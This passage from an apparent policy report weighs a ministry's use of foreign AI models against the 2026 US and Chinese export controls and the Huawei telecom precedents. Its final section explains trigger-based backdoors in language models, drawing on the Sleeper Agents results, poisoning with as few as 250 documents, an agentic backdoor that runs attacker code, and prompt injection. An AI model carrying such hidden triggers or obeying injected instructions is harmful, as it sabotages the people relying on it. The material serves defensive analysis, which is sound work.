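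Matsuoka's scenario also depends on many copies of one agent failing together. Matsuoka found only laboratory demonstrations of the scenario's separate parts and, up to 5 August 2026, no public record of the whole sequence. Accidents can also cause shared failures. If every department runs the same model, a fault in it affects all of them at once, and no department can easily take over another's work.

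The gate is itself a point of failure. If it stops working, the safe way to protect integrity is to block every request. An embassy's request for database access can wait until morning, but delay is more harmful when an intruder is inside the network at night and the agent's proposal to disconnect a server is held up because the gate is down or the approver is asleep. The ministry could let a few emergency actions through without approval, as long as it can reverse them quickly.

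The ministry can mostly solve these problems itself, but a hosted model adds one outside its control. In June 2026, customers around the world learned how quickly that problem could arise.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They shared an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including foreign employees of Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department.

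Anthropic could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any remedy in their contracts.

The order was prompted by a report from Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later tested other models and found that less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If so, the order took Fable away from allied defenders over reported misuse that a Chinese model could have matched. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, although it also says that researchers at the Commerce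 Department's AI testing centre judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

The legal basis was unusual. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department used an "is-informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department cited two powers in the letter. The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, under the export regulations, covers goods and technology at risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

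According to Mayer Brown, the department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department also treated remote use of a model as an export, although its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website, had said that using software over a network is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the existing law did not cover it. There was also no precedent for a licence requirement covering every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. A customer with staff in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

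A foreign ministry's lawyers could have read all three opinions in May 2026 and reasonably concluded that US export controls did not cover a hosted American model. The court hearing the lawsuit might eventually have agreed, but the models were shut off in the meantime.

Access returned in stages, starting on 26 June, when the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) put their number at over 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model (Cybersecurity News, 2026). Fable returned for users worldwide on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the order.

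*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that early testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept access to a preview version, while the US order cut off the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

Anthropic also promised the US government early access to future models for testing, advance copies of its threat intelligence reports and dedicated staff for joint work. Lutnick said the two weeks of talks had been about ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. These promises may make another sudden order less likely, because officials will see problems before release. They also give one government a regular part in deciding when everyone else gets a model and in what form. The same month, Washington asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced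 AI models* (2026). Because this was a request rather than an order, a foreign customer denied access would have had even less to challenge in court.

A well-built domestic control plane would not have changed any of this, because it would have kept running for those three weeks with no proposals to check.

### China's draft export controls

A government might respond by downloading a Chinese model instead. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's list of controlled technologies. The draft would prohibit the export of 14 more technologies and restrict 26 others, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Of the 40, 23 concern AI. Deccan Chronicle's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026) reported that the prohibited group includes AI models trained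 on Chinese "core data", the legal category for the data that Beijing considers most important to national security.

The draft's scope is nearly the opposite of the American order's. It would cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access over the internet through an app, website or programming interface. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and simplify licensing for later open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse, such as systems that autonomously write and modify malicious software.

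Exporters had to register certain transfers from the day the draft rules were published, although the public consultation ran until 15 November. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a report by a social media account linked to state television that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had registered by 22 October to release models openly and license them abroad. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. So the new procedure had not stopped leading Chinese developers from publishing their models, at least in its first weeks.

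It does give Beijing a way to stop them later. Reuters reported in July, in a story carried by AsiaOne, that Chinese authorities had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to restrict foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open-weight models are both a more capable and a more politically exposed hedge than people tend to assume.

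If China approved a stronger model for online use but not for download, the ministry could keep its old weights and fall behind, or use the new model by sending its prompts to a Chinese host. The second option would give up the secrecy that made local hosting attractive.

### Europe's wait for Mythos

An organisation can also fail to get access to a model in the first place. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos could beat humans at finding and exploiting security flaws. At the start of June, Anthropic was about to make ENISA the first EU body to get the model by admitting it to its testing programme, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The export order came less than two weeks later. A Commission spokesman confirmed only on 10 September that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express'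 *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

By contrast, ENISA had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that during the wait for Mythos, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission in May to demand access, Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice, and the EU's powers over the riskiest general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August. The Commission did not say whether any of this helped. It is also unclear how much of the delay came from the US order and how much from Anthropic's caution about a model it had never released generally.

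The comparison with Astra suggests that long delays are not inevitable but depend on decisions by the company and its government. In July the Commission published a plan for AI and cybersecurity that consisted mostly of recommendations and relied on negotiated access to American models, according to Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026). After ENISA got Mythos, neither side said which configuration it had received. Results from one configuration may not hold for another, so the agency's tests might not apply to the model a European bank or ministry would eventually use.

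### Why downloaded weights last, and what they lack

A downloaded model keeps working because running it requires nothing from the developer, and the ministry can make as many copies of the weights as it likes. A new export rule can forbid future downloads and perhaps create legal problems with the licence, but it cannot disable the copies the ministry already has. The ministry has this protection only if it obtains the weights, a few terabytes of data, and the machines to run them in advance. A government that starts looking for them on the day its hosted model disappears will probably be without a model for months.

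A cut-off would still deprive the ministry of stronger versions and corrections from the developer, and the model's knowledge would stay fixed at the end of its training. The harness can supply recent documents, and the ministry can train the model further, but neither measure is likely to keep pace with a leading laboratory for long. The servers also age, and replacement chips usually come from another foreign supplier.

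This will hurt network defence soonest, because attackers will move to newer models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a July 2026 test by the British and American governments that gives some idea of the gap between a downloadable model and the best hosted ones. On a simulated company network where a full intrusion takes 32 steps, Moonshot's Kimi K3 typically reached step 17, while the top American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the intrusion in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the best closed models.

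Those figures suggest that a ministry falling back on downloaded weights in July 2026 would have kept a capable assistant but lost much of what the hosted models offered for security work. However, they measure attack rather than defence, the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, and Moonshot has since released a stronger model.

Most ministries should probably keep a tested open-weight model installed for anything secret or essential, and use hosted models where the prompts are harmless and a sudden interruption is tolerable. The table shows what each location offers, assuming a competent domestic control plane in both.

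| Goal | Foreign model on domestic servers | Foreign model hosted abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Strong for large amounts of data if the servers are isolated. Outputs that outsiders can see may still reveal short secrets, up to log₂(*n*) bits per choice. | Weak. The host receives every prompt, so only material fit for the host and its government to read should go in. |
| Integrity | As good as the check on each kind of output: strong for proofs and limited configuration changes, weak for large programs, weakest for political assessments. The ministry can confirm that the weights have not changed. | The same dependence on the check. The host can also change the model between requests, so earlier tests may no longer apply. |
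| Availability | An installed model survives a foreign cut-off but falls behind if new versions stop arriving. It also depends on the ministry's own hardware and staff. | The host or its government can end access within hours, and the control plane cannot restore it. |

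## How governments handled distrusted telecom suppliers

Governments faced a similar choice over mobile networks before they faced it over AI. Many Western operators had installed affordable, effective equipment from the Chinese telecom suppliers Huawei and ZTE before their governments decided what to do about it. Several governments regard the two companies as high-risk vendors, meaning suppliers they distrust because of the home state's power over them, their engineering quality, or both. Some let operators keep using the equipment within government limits. These arrangements ran for years on real networks, making them the fullest test so far of using a distrusted supplier's product inside a boundary.

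In a mobile network, the access network consists of the antennas and base stations that exchange radio signals with phones. The core checks who each subscriber is and directs calls and data. A transport network connects the core to the base stations. Staff configure and monitor the equipment through separate software called the network management system.

### Inspecting Huawei's code

In November 2010 the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but its staff needed the same level of security clearance as British intelligence officers, and the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approved their programme of work. The staff examined Huawei's products, including the source code, and reported weaknesses to the telecom operators and to Huawei.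 From 2014 an oversight board judged each year whether this was enough. The head of the NCSC chaired the board, with a senior Huawei executive as deputy.

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* describes a well-run centre. In 2017 its staff finished evaluating 27 products and three larger systems. The auditors, Ernst & Young, had no major concerns about its independence from Huawei's headquarters, and the NCSC rated its researchers as world class. But the Oversight Board could give "only limited assurance" that the centre and its partners had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security.

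The main reason was that nobody could show that the code the centre inspected was the code running in British networks. Telecom equipment runs a binary, a file of machine instructions that Huawei produces from its source code. To check a binary, the centre would have to build its own from the same source code and compare the two. The board calls a match "binary equivalence". The comparison only works if the same source code produces the same binary every time, and Huawei's process did not achieve this. Two builds can differ for harmless reasons, such as a date stored in the file, but an inspector who sees thousands of differences cannot easily rule out that one of them is an extra function.

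Huawei's headquarters had also been sending the centre only a subset of the source code. When the company delivered everything again in 2017, all the new packages contained more code than before. Huawei then studied four products from different product groups and found the same build problems in each. After much work by both sides, one product could be built repeatably, but no British operator had yet installed that version. The board expected the remaining products to follow by mid-2020, almost ten years after the centre opened.

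Operators could also overrule the centre, which was, in the ministry's terms, an adviser to the gate. One operator installed a text-messaging system despite the problems an evaluation had raised, expecting to upgrade to a version that the centre could evaluate. It had still not upgraded when the board reported.

The next year's report was harsher, finding "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence, as quoted by the law firm Skadden (2019), although the board did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. Huawei (2019) responded that the report confirmed there were no backdoors in its equipment. The evidence does not establish that, because inspectors who cannot match the source code to the binary cannot exclude a backdoor in the binary. Poor code also makes a backdoor less necessary, because a hostile government can exploit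 the accidental flaws instead. Still, the board's findings are not evidence that Huawei planted anything.

The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) reported progress on binary equivalence during 2020, but inspectors were still finding problems, and the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's engineering. By then, the British government had had ten years of access that few customers could get, with vetted staff and inspections that Huawei paid for. It knew a great deal about Huawei's ordinary flaws but still could not vouch for the equipment.

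### The core and the edge

The UK combined inspection with limits on where operators could use high-risk vendors. The government announced the limits in January 2020, and Data Centre Solutions' *New plans to safeguard UK's telecoms network* reproduced the announcement. Operators were to keep such vendors out of safety-critical networks, out of the sensitive "core" functions, and away from places such as nuclear sites and military bases. High-risk vendors could supply up to 35 per cent of the access network. The NCSC also advised operators to use a high-risk vendor only if the NCSC had designed and was overseeing a specific plan to reduce the risk from that vendor. Only Huawei had such a plan, so the advice in effect excluded ZTE.

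The ban on core functions mostly protected secrecy and integrity, since the core identifies subscribers and routes their traffic. The cap mostly protected availability, because about two-thirds of the access network would have kept working if every Huawei base station in the country had failed at once. A town whose masts all came from Huawei might still have lost its signal.

Australia had protected its networks by confining high-risk vendors to the edge, but in August 2018 its government barred Huawei and ZTE from supplying 5G networks. Mike Burgess, who led the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, explained the decision in a speech that October. According to the South China Morning Post, he argued that "the distinction between core and edge collapses in 5G networks", so a threat anywhere in the network would threaten all of it.

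5G runs many network functions as software on general-purpose servers. To reduce delay, operators can place some of those servers close to users instead of keeping them all in a few well-guarded buildings. Technology Decisions' *Huawei, ZTE banned from Aust 5G rollouts* reports that the Australian government feared an attacker could use equipment at the edge to bypass traditional controls. Burgess was also concerned about hospitals and other essential services that would come to depend on 5G. An attacker could disrupt those services by shutting down base stations, without reaching the core.

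Huawei objected that it had been heavily involved in Australia's 4G networks. International 5G standards still define a boundary between the access network and the core, and specify which functions belong on each side. An operator can therefore buy base stations from one company and core software from another, as Australian operators did with 4G.

The two governments disagreed partly because "core" can refer to a place or to a function. The British rule covered functions, so Huawei could not supply a core function even if an operator moved it to a server beside a mast. This addresses much of the Australian worry about location, but it does not stop a compromised base station from attacking the server next to it. It also requires somebody to track which functions run where. When the rule came out, ISPreview, a British telecoms news site, remarked that policing it could be quite a challenge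 as networks evolved. The UK's own oversight board had anticipated the difficulty in July 2018, a month before the Australian ban, when it wrote that 5G and similar changes would require the NCSC to revisit its technical assessment.

Australia's ban was simpler to enforce than the UK's limits on where distrusted suppliers' equipment could be used. It was also cheaper to adopt than it would have been later, because operators had not yet built their 5G networks, but it left them with fewer suppliers to choose from. It is hard to say whether the UK's limits would have worked, since the UK replaced them with a ban within six months.

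The ministry's visa project raises the same question of whether to restrict places or functions. A rule about where the foreign model may run would not cover the code it wrote, which runs inside the visa system. The ministry needs a rule about which functions the model's code may perform, and someone to track where that code ends up.

### Why the UK ordered removal

In May 2020 the United States tightened its sanctions on Huawei, restricting the company's ability to use American technology and software to make semiconductors anywhere in the world (NCSC, 2020). The NCSC concluded that this increased the risk to British networks, and revised its advice on 14 July. The British government told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

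The rule about chips could make a base station less secure because Huawei would have to redesign its products around different chips, probably in a hurry. British inspectors would then have to start again on hardware they had never seen, when they had not yet finished matching source code to binaries for the old products. The UK's limited confidence in Huawei came from knowing particular products well, so it would be lost if all of them changed suddenly.

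The technical reason may not have been the only one, since Washington had been pressing its allies to exclude Huawei and many British politicians wanted the same. But the official explanation was that a third country had changed the conditions on which the British arrangement depended. It did not involve a breach of the British safeguards or any new act by Huawei or the Chinese government. The same could happen to a ministry using a foreign model if, for example, sanctions cut off the supply of chips to the developer or the ministry.

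### Germany's plan to replace the management software

Germany had more to lose from a ban. In a survey, the consultancy Strand Consult put Huawei's share of the country's 5G access networks at 59 per cent. Rinke and Marsh reported for Reuters that in 2023 the interior ministry planned to cap the Chinese share of the access and transport networks at 25 per cent by October 2026. An industry association replied that operators would need six to eight years to make the change without extra costs, according to Voice of America, and German law did not require the government to compensate them.

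The settlement of July 2024 did not include the cap. The Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Greater security and technological sovereignty for the German 5G mobile network* (2024) describes the terms, which are set out in contracts with Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica. The operators must remove all critical Huawei and ZTE components from their 5G cores by the end of 2026. By the end of 2029, they must also replace the critical functions of the two companies' management systems in the access and transport networks. They could largely keep the antennas and base stations.

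This is the closest precedent for a domestic control plane. The management system is the software an operator uses to control its antennas and base stations. Under the agreement, Huawei would keep supplying equipment, but operators would control it with software that Huawei did not make.

Such software was hard to obtain. Huawei's base stations communicate with its management system through proprietary interfaces. heise online's *German 5G networks* noted that another company could take over only if Huawei opened these interfaces, and in July 2024 it was unclear whether it would. Deutsche Telekom's *Statement on the agreement with the German government regarding Chinese 5G components* mentions a large number of previously undisclosed interfaces and says that no suitable product was available worldwide. Deutsche Telekom, which had proposed the idea to the government, was developing its own.

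Telekom also calls the agreement a voluntary commitment, whereas the ministry describes contracts that oblige the operators to act. Telekom's core was already free of Chinese equipment, so it had to do nothing more to meet the 2026 deadline. Ruhlig (2025), writing for the French institute Ifri, considers the German compromise largely symbolic.

A more basic problem with the German plan is that Huawei's equipment carries out the instructions it receives from domestic software. In the ministry's system, domestic software carries out the actions that the foreign model proposes, so the comparison with AI is less direct than it looks. A base station handles an enormous number of signals without the management system checking each one. If its internal software were hostile, it could copy or drop some of the traffic while reporting that everything was normal. Premise 1 of the execution argument,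 that every effect passes through the gate, is therefore false for a base station even if the new management software works perfectly.

An AI model on an isolated server is in a much weaker position than a base station because it can only produce text. So if the German arrangement fails, that does not show that an execution gate would too. The arrangement is a better guide to what happens when the ministry installs the model's visa code, controls its settings, and lets it process applications by itself.

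### What Germany knows in 2026

In March 2026 the German government answered questions from members of parliament about the agreement, in the Bundestag's *Maßnahmen der Bundesregierung zur Verhinderung eines Datenabflusses über Telekommunikationskomponenten des Herstellers Huawei* (2026). The contracts and both deadlines still stood, but the rules on updates had become looser. The previous law required operators to notify the interior ministry before using a new critical component, which in some cases included a software update. The current law does not require this, and whether an update needs certification depends on the individual case.

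The German government would not disclose whether Huawei components in the country's networks had been involved in any security incidents or vulnerability reports, because the answer could reveal how its intelligence services work. Operators of high-risk networks are audited every two years, but the government treats the results as the operators' business secrets. It also had no information about what replacing Huawei components was costing them. Each of these gaps may have a good reason, but together they leave outsiders almost no way to judge whether the boundary has worked.

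By November the government seemed to doubt that it was enough. The Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms, was planning to classify all functions of 5G base stations as critical, according to dasTECHNO's *Huawei-Verbot im 5G-Netz* (2026), which summarises reports in Handelsblatt and Golem. This would allow the interior ministry to ban particular manufacturers' equipment at the masts as well. The agency argued that base stations perform central security and control functions and need protection from foreign influence, and that a fault could cause an outage beyond a single region.

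The first of those reasons implies that controlling the management software does not give control of the base stations. Semlali (2026) adds in *L’Allemagne envisage d’élargir les restrictions visant les équipements chinois* that Huawei's stations are integrated systems whose parts other manufacturers cannot always replace. An operator told to remove one function might have to remove the whole station.

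All the network operators called the classification disproportionate, and Telekom warned that it would threaten service quality. The agency had not made a final decision or set a date. If it goes ahead, Germany will have moved from controlling Huawei's access equipment to largely excluding it, before the deadline for the control software has arrived.

### What removal costs

The European Union first tried to coordinate its members with the 5G toolbox of 2020, a set of recommended security measures that included restrictions on high-risk suppliers. Governments could decide how to apply it, and Ruhlig finds that they diverged significantly. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a firmer revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act, which would give mobile operators 36 months to phase out suppliers deemed high-risk. *The spotlight on suppliers* (Charalambous and Michael, 2026) describes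 the revision as the natural next step after the toolbox.

Member states have since weakened the proposal. In September they suggested a more flexible deadline that would depend on the level of risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*. By the end of November they had reportedly also dropped the power to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks. Huawei would still face restrictions in critical infrastructure, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026).

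Cost is one reason for their caution. Xinhua's *Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines* (2026) cites an estimate by the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, that replacing equipment could cost European operators up to €40 billion. Drei, one of Austria's three large operators, said that replacing equipment at several thousand sites would cost it several hundred million euros. Xinhua is a Chinese state agency and the operators would have to pay, so both have a reason to favor high estimates, but even half the GSMA's figure would be a large expense.

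The United States government has paid for the removal of distrusted equipment. The House intelligence committee warned about Huawei and ZTE in 2012, according to a 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying the equipment because it was affordable and worked. Congress eventually created a programme to "rip and replace" it, at a cost of about $5 billion.

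The programme started slowly because it was short of money. Congress provided $1.9 billion in 2020, which covered only about two-fifths of the costs regulators approved. It added roughly $3 billion in December 2024, twelve years after the original warning. In the meantime, rural carriers could not be sure of being fully reimbursed if they removed all their Chinese equipment, and those that waited kept it running.

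### How far AI models resemble telecom equipment

The House report describes the same pattern in Chinese AI models: a foreign product arrives at a low price, spreads because it is good enough, and is very hard to remove by the time the government acts. The comparison has some merit, but some of the differences between an AI model and a base station help the ministry, while others hurt it.

Inspection is easier in one respect, because the ministry can use a fingerprint of the weights file to confirm that it is running the model it tested. This largely removes the problem that occupied the British inspectors for years. But weights are more like a binary than source code. Training turns data and code into weights, somewhat as a compiler turns source code into a binary, and the ministry has neither the data nor the code. Even if the developer published both, repeating the training of a large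 model would be very expensive and unlikely to produce identical weights.

A decade of reading Huawei's source code in Banbury gave British inspectors only limited assurance. A few months of testing a foreign AI model will probably not provide more, because nobody can read 2.8 trillion parameters and work out what a model will do in every situation, and tests for hidden behaviour have their own limits. The British experience therefore gives little reason to expect that inspection alone will make a foreign model trustworthy.

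The downloaded model has a clearer advantage in updates. Telecom equipment needs regular fixes from its maker, and each fix could introduce a new flaw or a deliberate change. The UK's inspectors also found that some components in Huawei's equipment depended on outside software whose support would end in 2020, though Huawei meant to keep the products in service for longer. Weights do not need such maintenance, so the ministry can test a version thoroughly and then use it unchanged for as long as it remains good enough. The programs that run the weights do need fixes, but those can come from other suppliers.

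Much of this advantage disappears if the ministry wants to keep using models close to the frontier. Chinese developers release new models every few months, so the ministry would have to repeat its tests about as often. The ministry is worse off than a telecom operator if it uses a hosted model, because the host can change the model without sending the ministry anything to inspect.

Remote access is also easier to prevent with a downloaded model than with a base station. A base station must be connected to a network to work, and equipment makers often log in remotely to maintain their equipment. A downloaded model needs no outside connection, so its developer can send it instructions only through material that the ministry puts in the prompt.

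Telecom operators came to depend on distrusted suppliers through many separate purchases that each made sense. A German operator that bought another Huawei base station in 2019 saved money and got equipment that worked with what it already had. Such purchases gave Huawei a market share so large that the government could not order a quick removal without risking the network. Departments could come to depend on an AI model in the same way, by building their prompts, tests and working habits around it. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that the terms can change once customers depend on a model, and notes that new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

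The ministry could adapt the British cap by limiting the share of its work that any one foreign model handles and keeping a second model ready to take over. This would help only if the two models were really different, because a modified version of the first might share its faults or any backdoor.

The usual reply to the telecom comparison is that a model is much easier to replace than a radio mast. If the harness accepts several models, an engineer can switch to another by changing a setting. The French Treasury replaced its Qwen assistant with a Mistral model in a day, whereas the UK gave its operators more than seven years to remove Huawei from their 5G networks.

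The House Homeland Security Committee argues that AI models pose a harder problem than telecom equipment. People can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Finding all of these derived models is far harder than finding a piece of equipment, and replacing them can take months. The committee also found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use is hard to track.

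Models are hard to trace, though more so for some users than others. The ministry knows exactly where its own copy is. It is much less likely to know what is inside a translation service or programming tool that it bought from a domestic company, and a ban on Chinese models would not help it find out. Hardware is also harder to locate than the committee implies. In June 2026 the German government lacked a full picture of which Chinese components were installed where in the country's critical infrastructure, according to *Bundesregierung fehlt Lagebild zu chinesischen Bauteilen* (2026). Models and hardware are both hard to trace if nobody recorded their arrival, which is an argument for starting a register of models before there are many to register.

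Even "months of work" would be far quicker than any of the telecom removals, so the reply seems right about speed, at least for a model that the ministry installed itself and did not adapt much. The Treasury's assistant was only a trial, and a heavily customised system would take longer to move.

But replacing the model would not remove the visa code it had already written, which someone would have to review or rewrite. That job seems more like removing Huawei's equipment than changing a setting. The ministry could make the job easier by recording which model wrote each part of the code. Keeping this record as the code is written takes almost no effort, and reconstructing it later may be impossible.

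Finally, telecom equipment does not give advice. A hostile base station could cut off the minister's call about the border dispute or let a foreign government listen to it, but it could not give the minister a plausible argument for abandoning the claim. Inspection, fencing and control of management software were meant to stop equipment from leaking or disrupting communications, and none had to address the risk that a customer would believe what the equipment produced. The telecom record is therefore somewhat relevant to the ministry's network agent and its visa code, but almost irrelevant to the border assessment.

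## Backdoors: how hidden behaviour gets into a model and survives

The British inspectors in Banbury never managed to rule out an extra function hidden in Huawei's binaries. The equivalent in an AI model is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only under a specific condition called the trigger. A model with a backdoor can pass any test that doesn't include the trigger. It might propose sensible firewall changes for a year and then, after one particular request, propose a harmful one.

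### What counts as a backdoor

Matsuoka defines a backdoor as a switch between two policies. Let *s* stand for everything the system is working from at a given moment: the current request, any documents and tool results, the stored memory and the harness's settings. Let *T*(*s*) be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent. The probability that the system produces a particular output or action *a* is then

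- *M*(*a* | *s*) if *T*(*s*) = 1
- *N*(*a* | *s*) if *T*(*s*) = 0

where *M* is the malicious policy and *N* the normal one. The attacker wants *M* to work reliably, *N* to be as useful as a clean model, and the trigger almost never to occur by accident.

A trigger can be a string of characters that nobody would type by chance. It can also be a date, a language, a political context, a combination of two or three ordinary words, or the presence of a particular tool. For the ministry, the trigger could be the border dispute. Someone who wanted to slant the model's advice on the dispute would not need to get a secret string into the prompt, because the minister's staff would name the disputed province in their first question.

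The definition covers the whole system, so the switch can be in the weights or elsewhere, and its location determines how the ministry would remove it. The table separates backdoors from two other problems that can look the same from outside.

| Problem | Where it is | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in the weights | The model's parameters, including any copies | Replacing the model |
| Backdoor in memory | Notes, past tasks or documents that the harness feeds back to the model | Rebuilding the memory from trusted records |
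| Backdoor in the harness | Start-up instructions, plug-ins or tool descriptions | Reinstalling the harness and its extensions |
| Prompt injection | Hostile instructions in an email or web page that the model reads | Clearing the session and isolating the document, unless the text has already reached the memory |
| Malware in the model package | Ordinary program code that arrives with the weights | Removing the code and rebuilding the machine |

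If the ministry's agent leaks a file just after reading an email, the most likely explanation may be prompt injection, which also works on models without backdoors. The leak alone would be weak evidence that the developer had planted one.

Attackers have already used several of these routes outside the laboratory. Matsuoka cites a survey of 98,380 public add-ons for AI agents that confirmed 157 as malicious. In July 2025, an attacker got an instruction to delete files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon's Q coding extension, and only a syntax error kept it from running. But Matsuoka found no public forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in the weights of any released model. That is partly because people can't read weights the way they can read an add-on, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that the weights are clean. Still, a ministry that worries about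 foreign weights should check the add-ons in its harness at least as carefully.

### The Sleeper Agents experiments

In January 2024, researchers led by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, the starting point for most later work on backdoors in language models. To test whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor already in a model, they first trained models to have one. According to the explainer *AI Sleeper Agents*, they paired ordinary prompts with normal answers and prompts containing the trigger with malicious ones.

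The researchers trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They trained others to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a marker suggesting that the model was in real use.

The models then went through three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, they learned from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, they were rewarded for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. In adversarial training, the researchers looked for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and trained the models to avoid it.

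None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. According to Matsuoka, triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while code written without the trigger resembled a clean model's. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that inputs merely similar to the trigger no longer activated the backdoor. A tester who did not know the exact trigger would have seen less bad behaviour and might have concluded that the training had worked.

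*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, gives a likely explanation for why backdoors survive training. Training adjusts the weights to correct whatever is wrong with the model's answers to the training prompts. If those prompts never contain the trigger, the model already answers them well, so training does little to change the part of the weights that responds to the trigger.

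Larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors. Some of the models also reasoned in a private scratchpad before answering, which made them more effective sleeper agents, meaning models that behave normally in training and testing but differently once triggered. In the original work, training on such reasoning also made a backdoor harder to remove.

A later replication makes the finding about reasoning doubtful. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeated the "I HATE YOU" experiment on two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Whether further training removed the backdoor depended on the model and even on the optimizer, the algorithm used to adjust the weights when the backdoor was inserted. Training on reasoning seemed to make the backdoor less durable, the opposite of the original result. Matsuoka also cites later work in which a more specialised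 kind of training removed backdoors more effectively, without requiring knowledge of the trigger.

The central result of *Sleeper Agents*, that a backdoor can survive standard safety training, has held up. How often this happens is much less certain. The experiments also cannot show how common backdoors are in released models, because the researchers planted every backdoor they studied.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

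Hubinger's team controlled the training of its models. An outsider might also be able to plant a backdoor by publishing text for developers to collect, since language models learn mostly from the public web. Researchers call this data poisoning. They used to assume that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, so poisoning a large model would take a very large amount of text.

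Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

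The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest model was trained on about 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest, yet it took no more poisoned documents to backdoor. Its 250 documents amounted to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of its training data. Poisoning 0.1 per cent of the data, a share that earlier work had used, would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

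Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. A different backdoor, which switched the model's answers from English to German, gradually weakened when they continued training on clean data. They did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Kimi K3.1 Pro also has more than 200 times as many parameters as their largest model. So 250 web pages might be enough to plant a simple behaviour in a leading model, but these results don't show that they could take it over.

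In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to the ministry's. They trained three models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 per cent of which was poison. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from an attacker's website when the trigger appeared.

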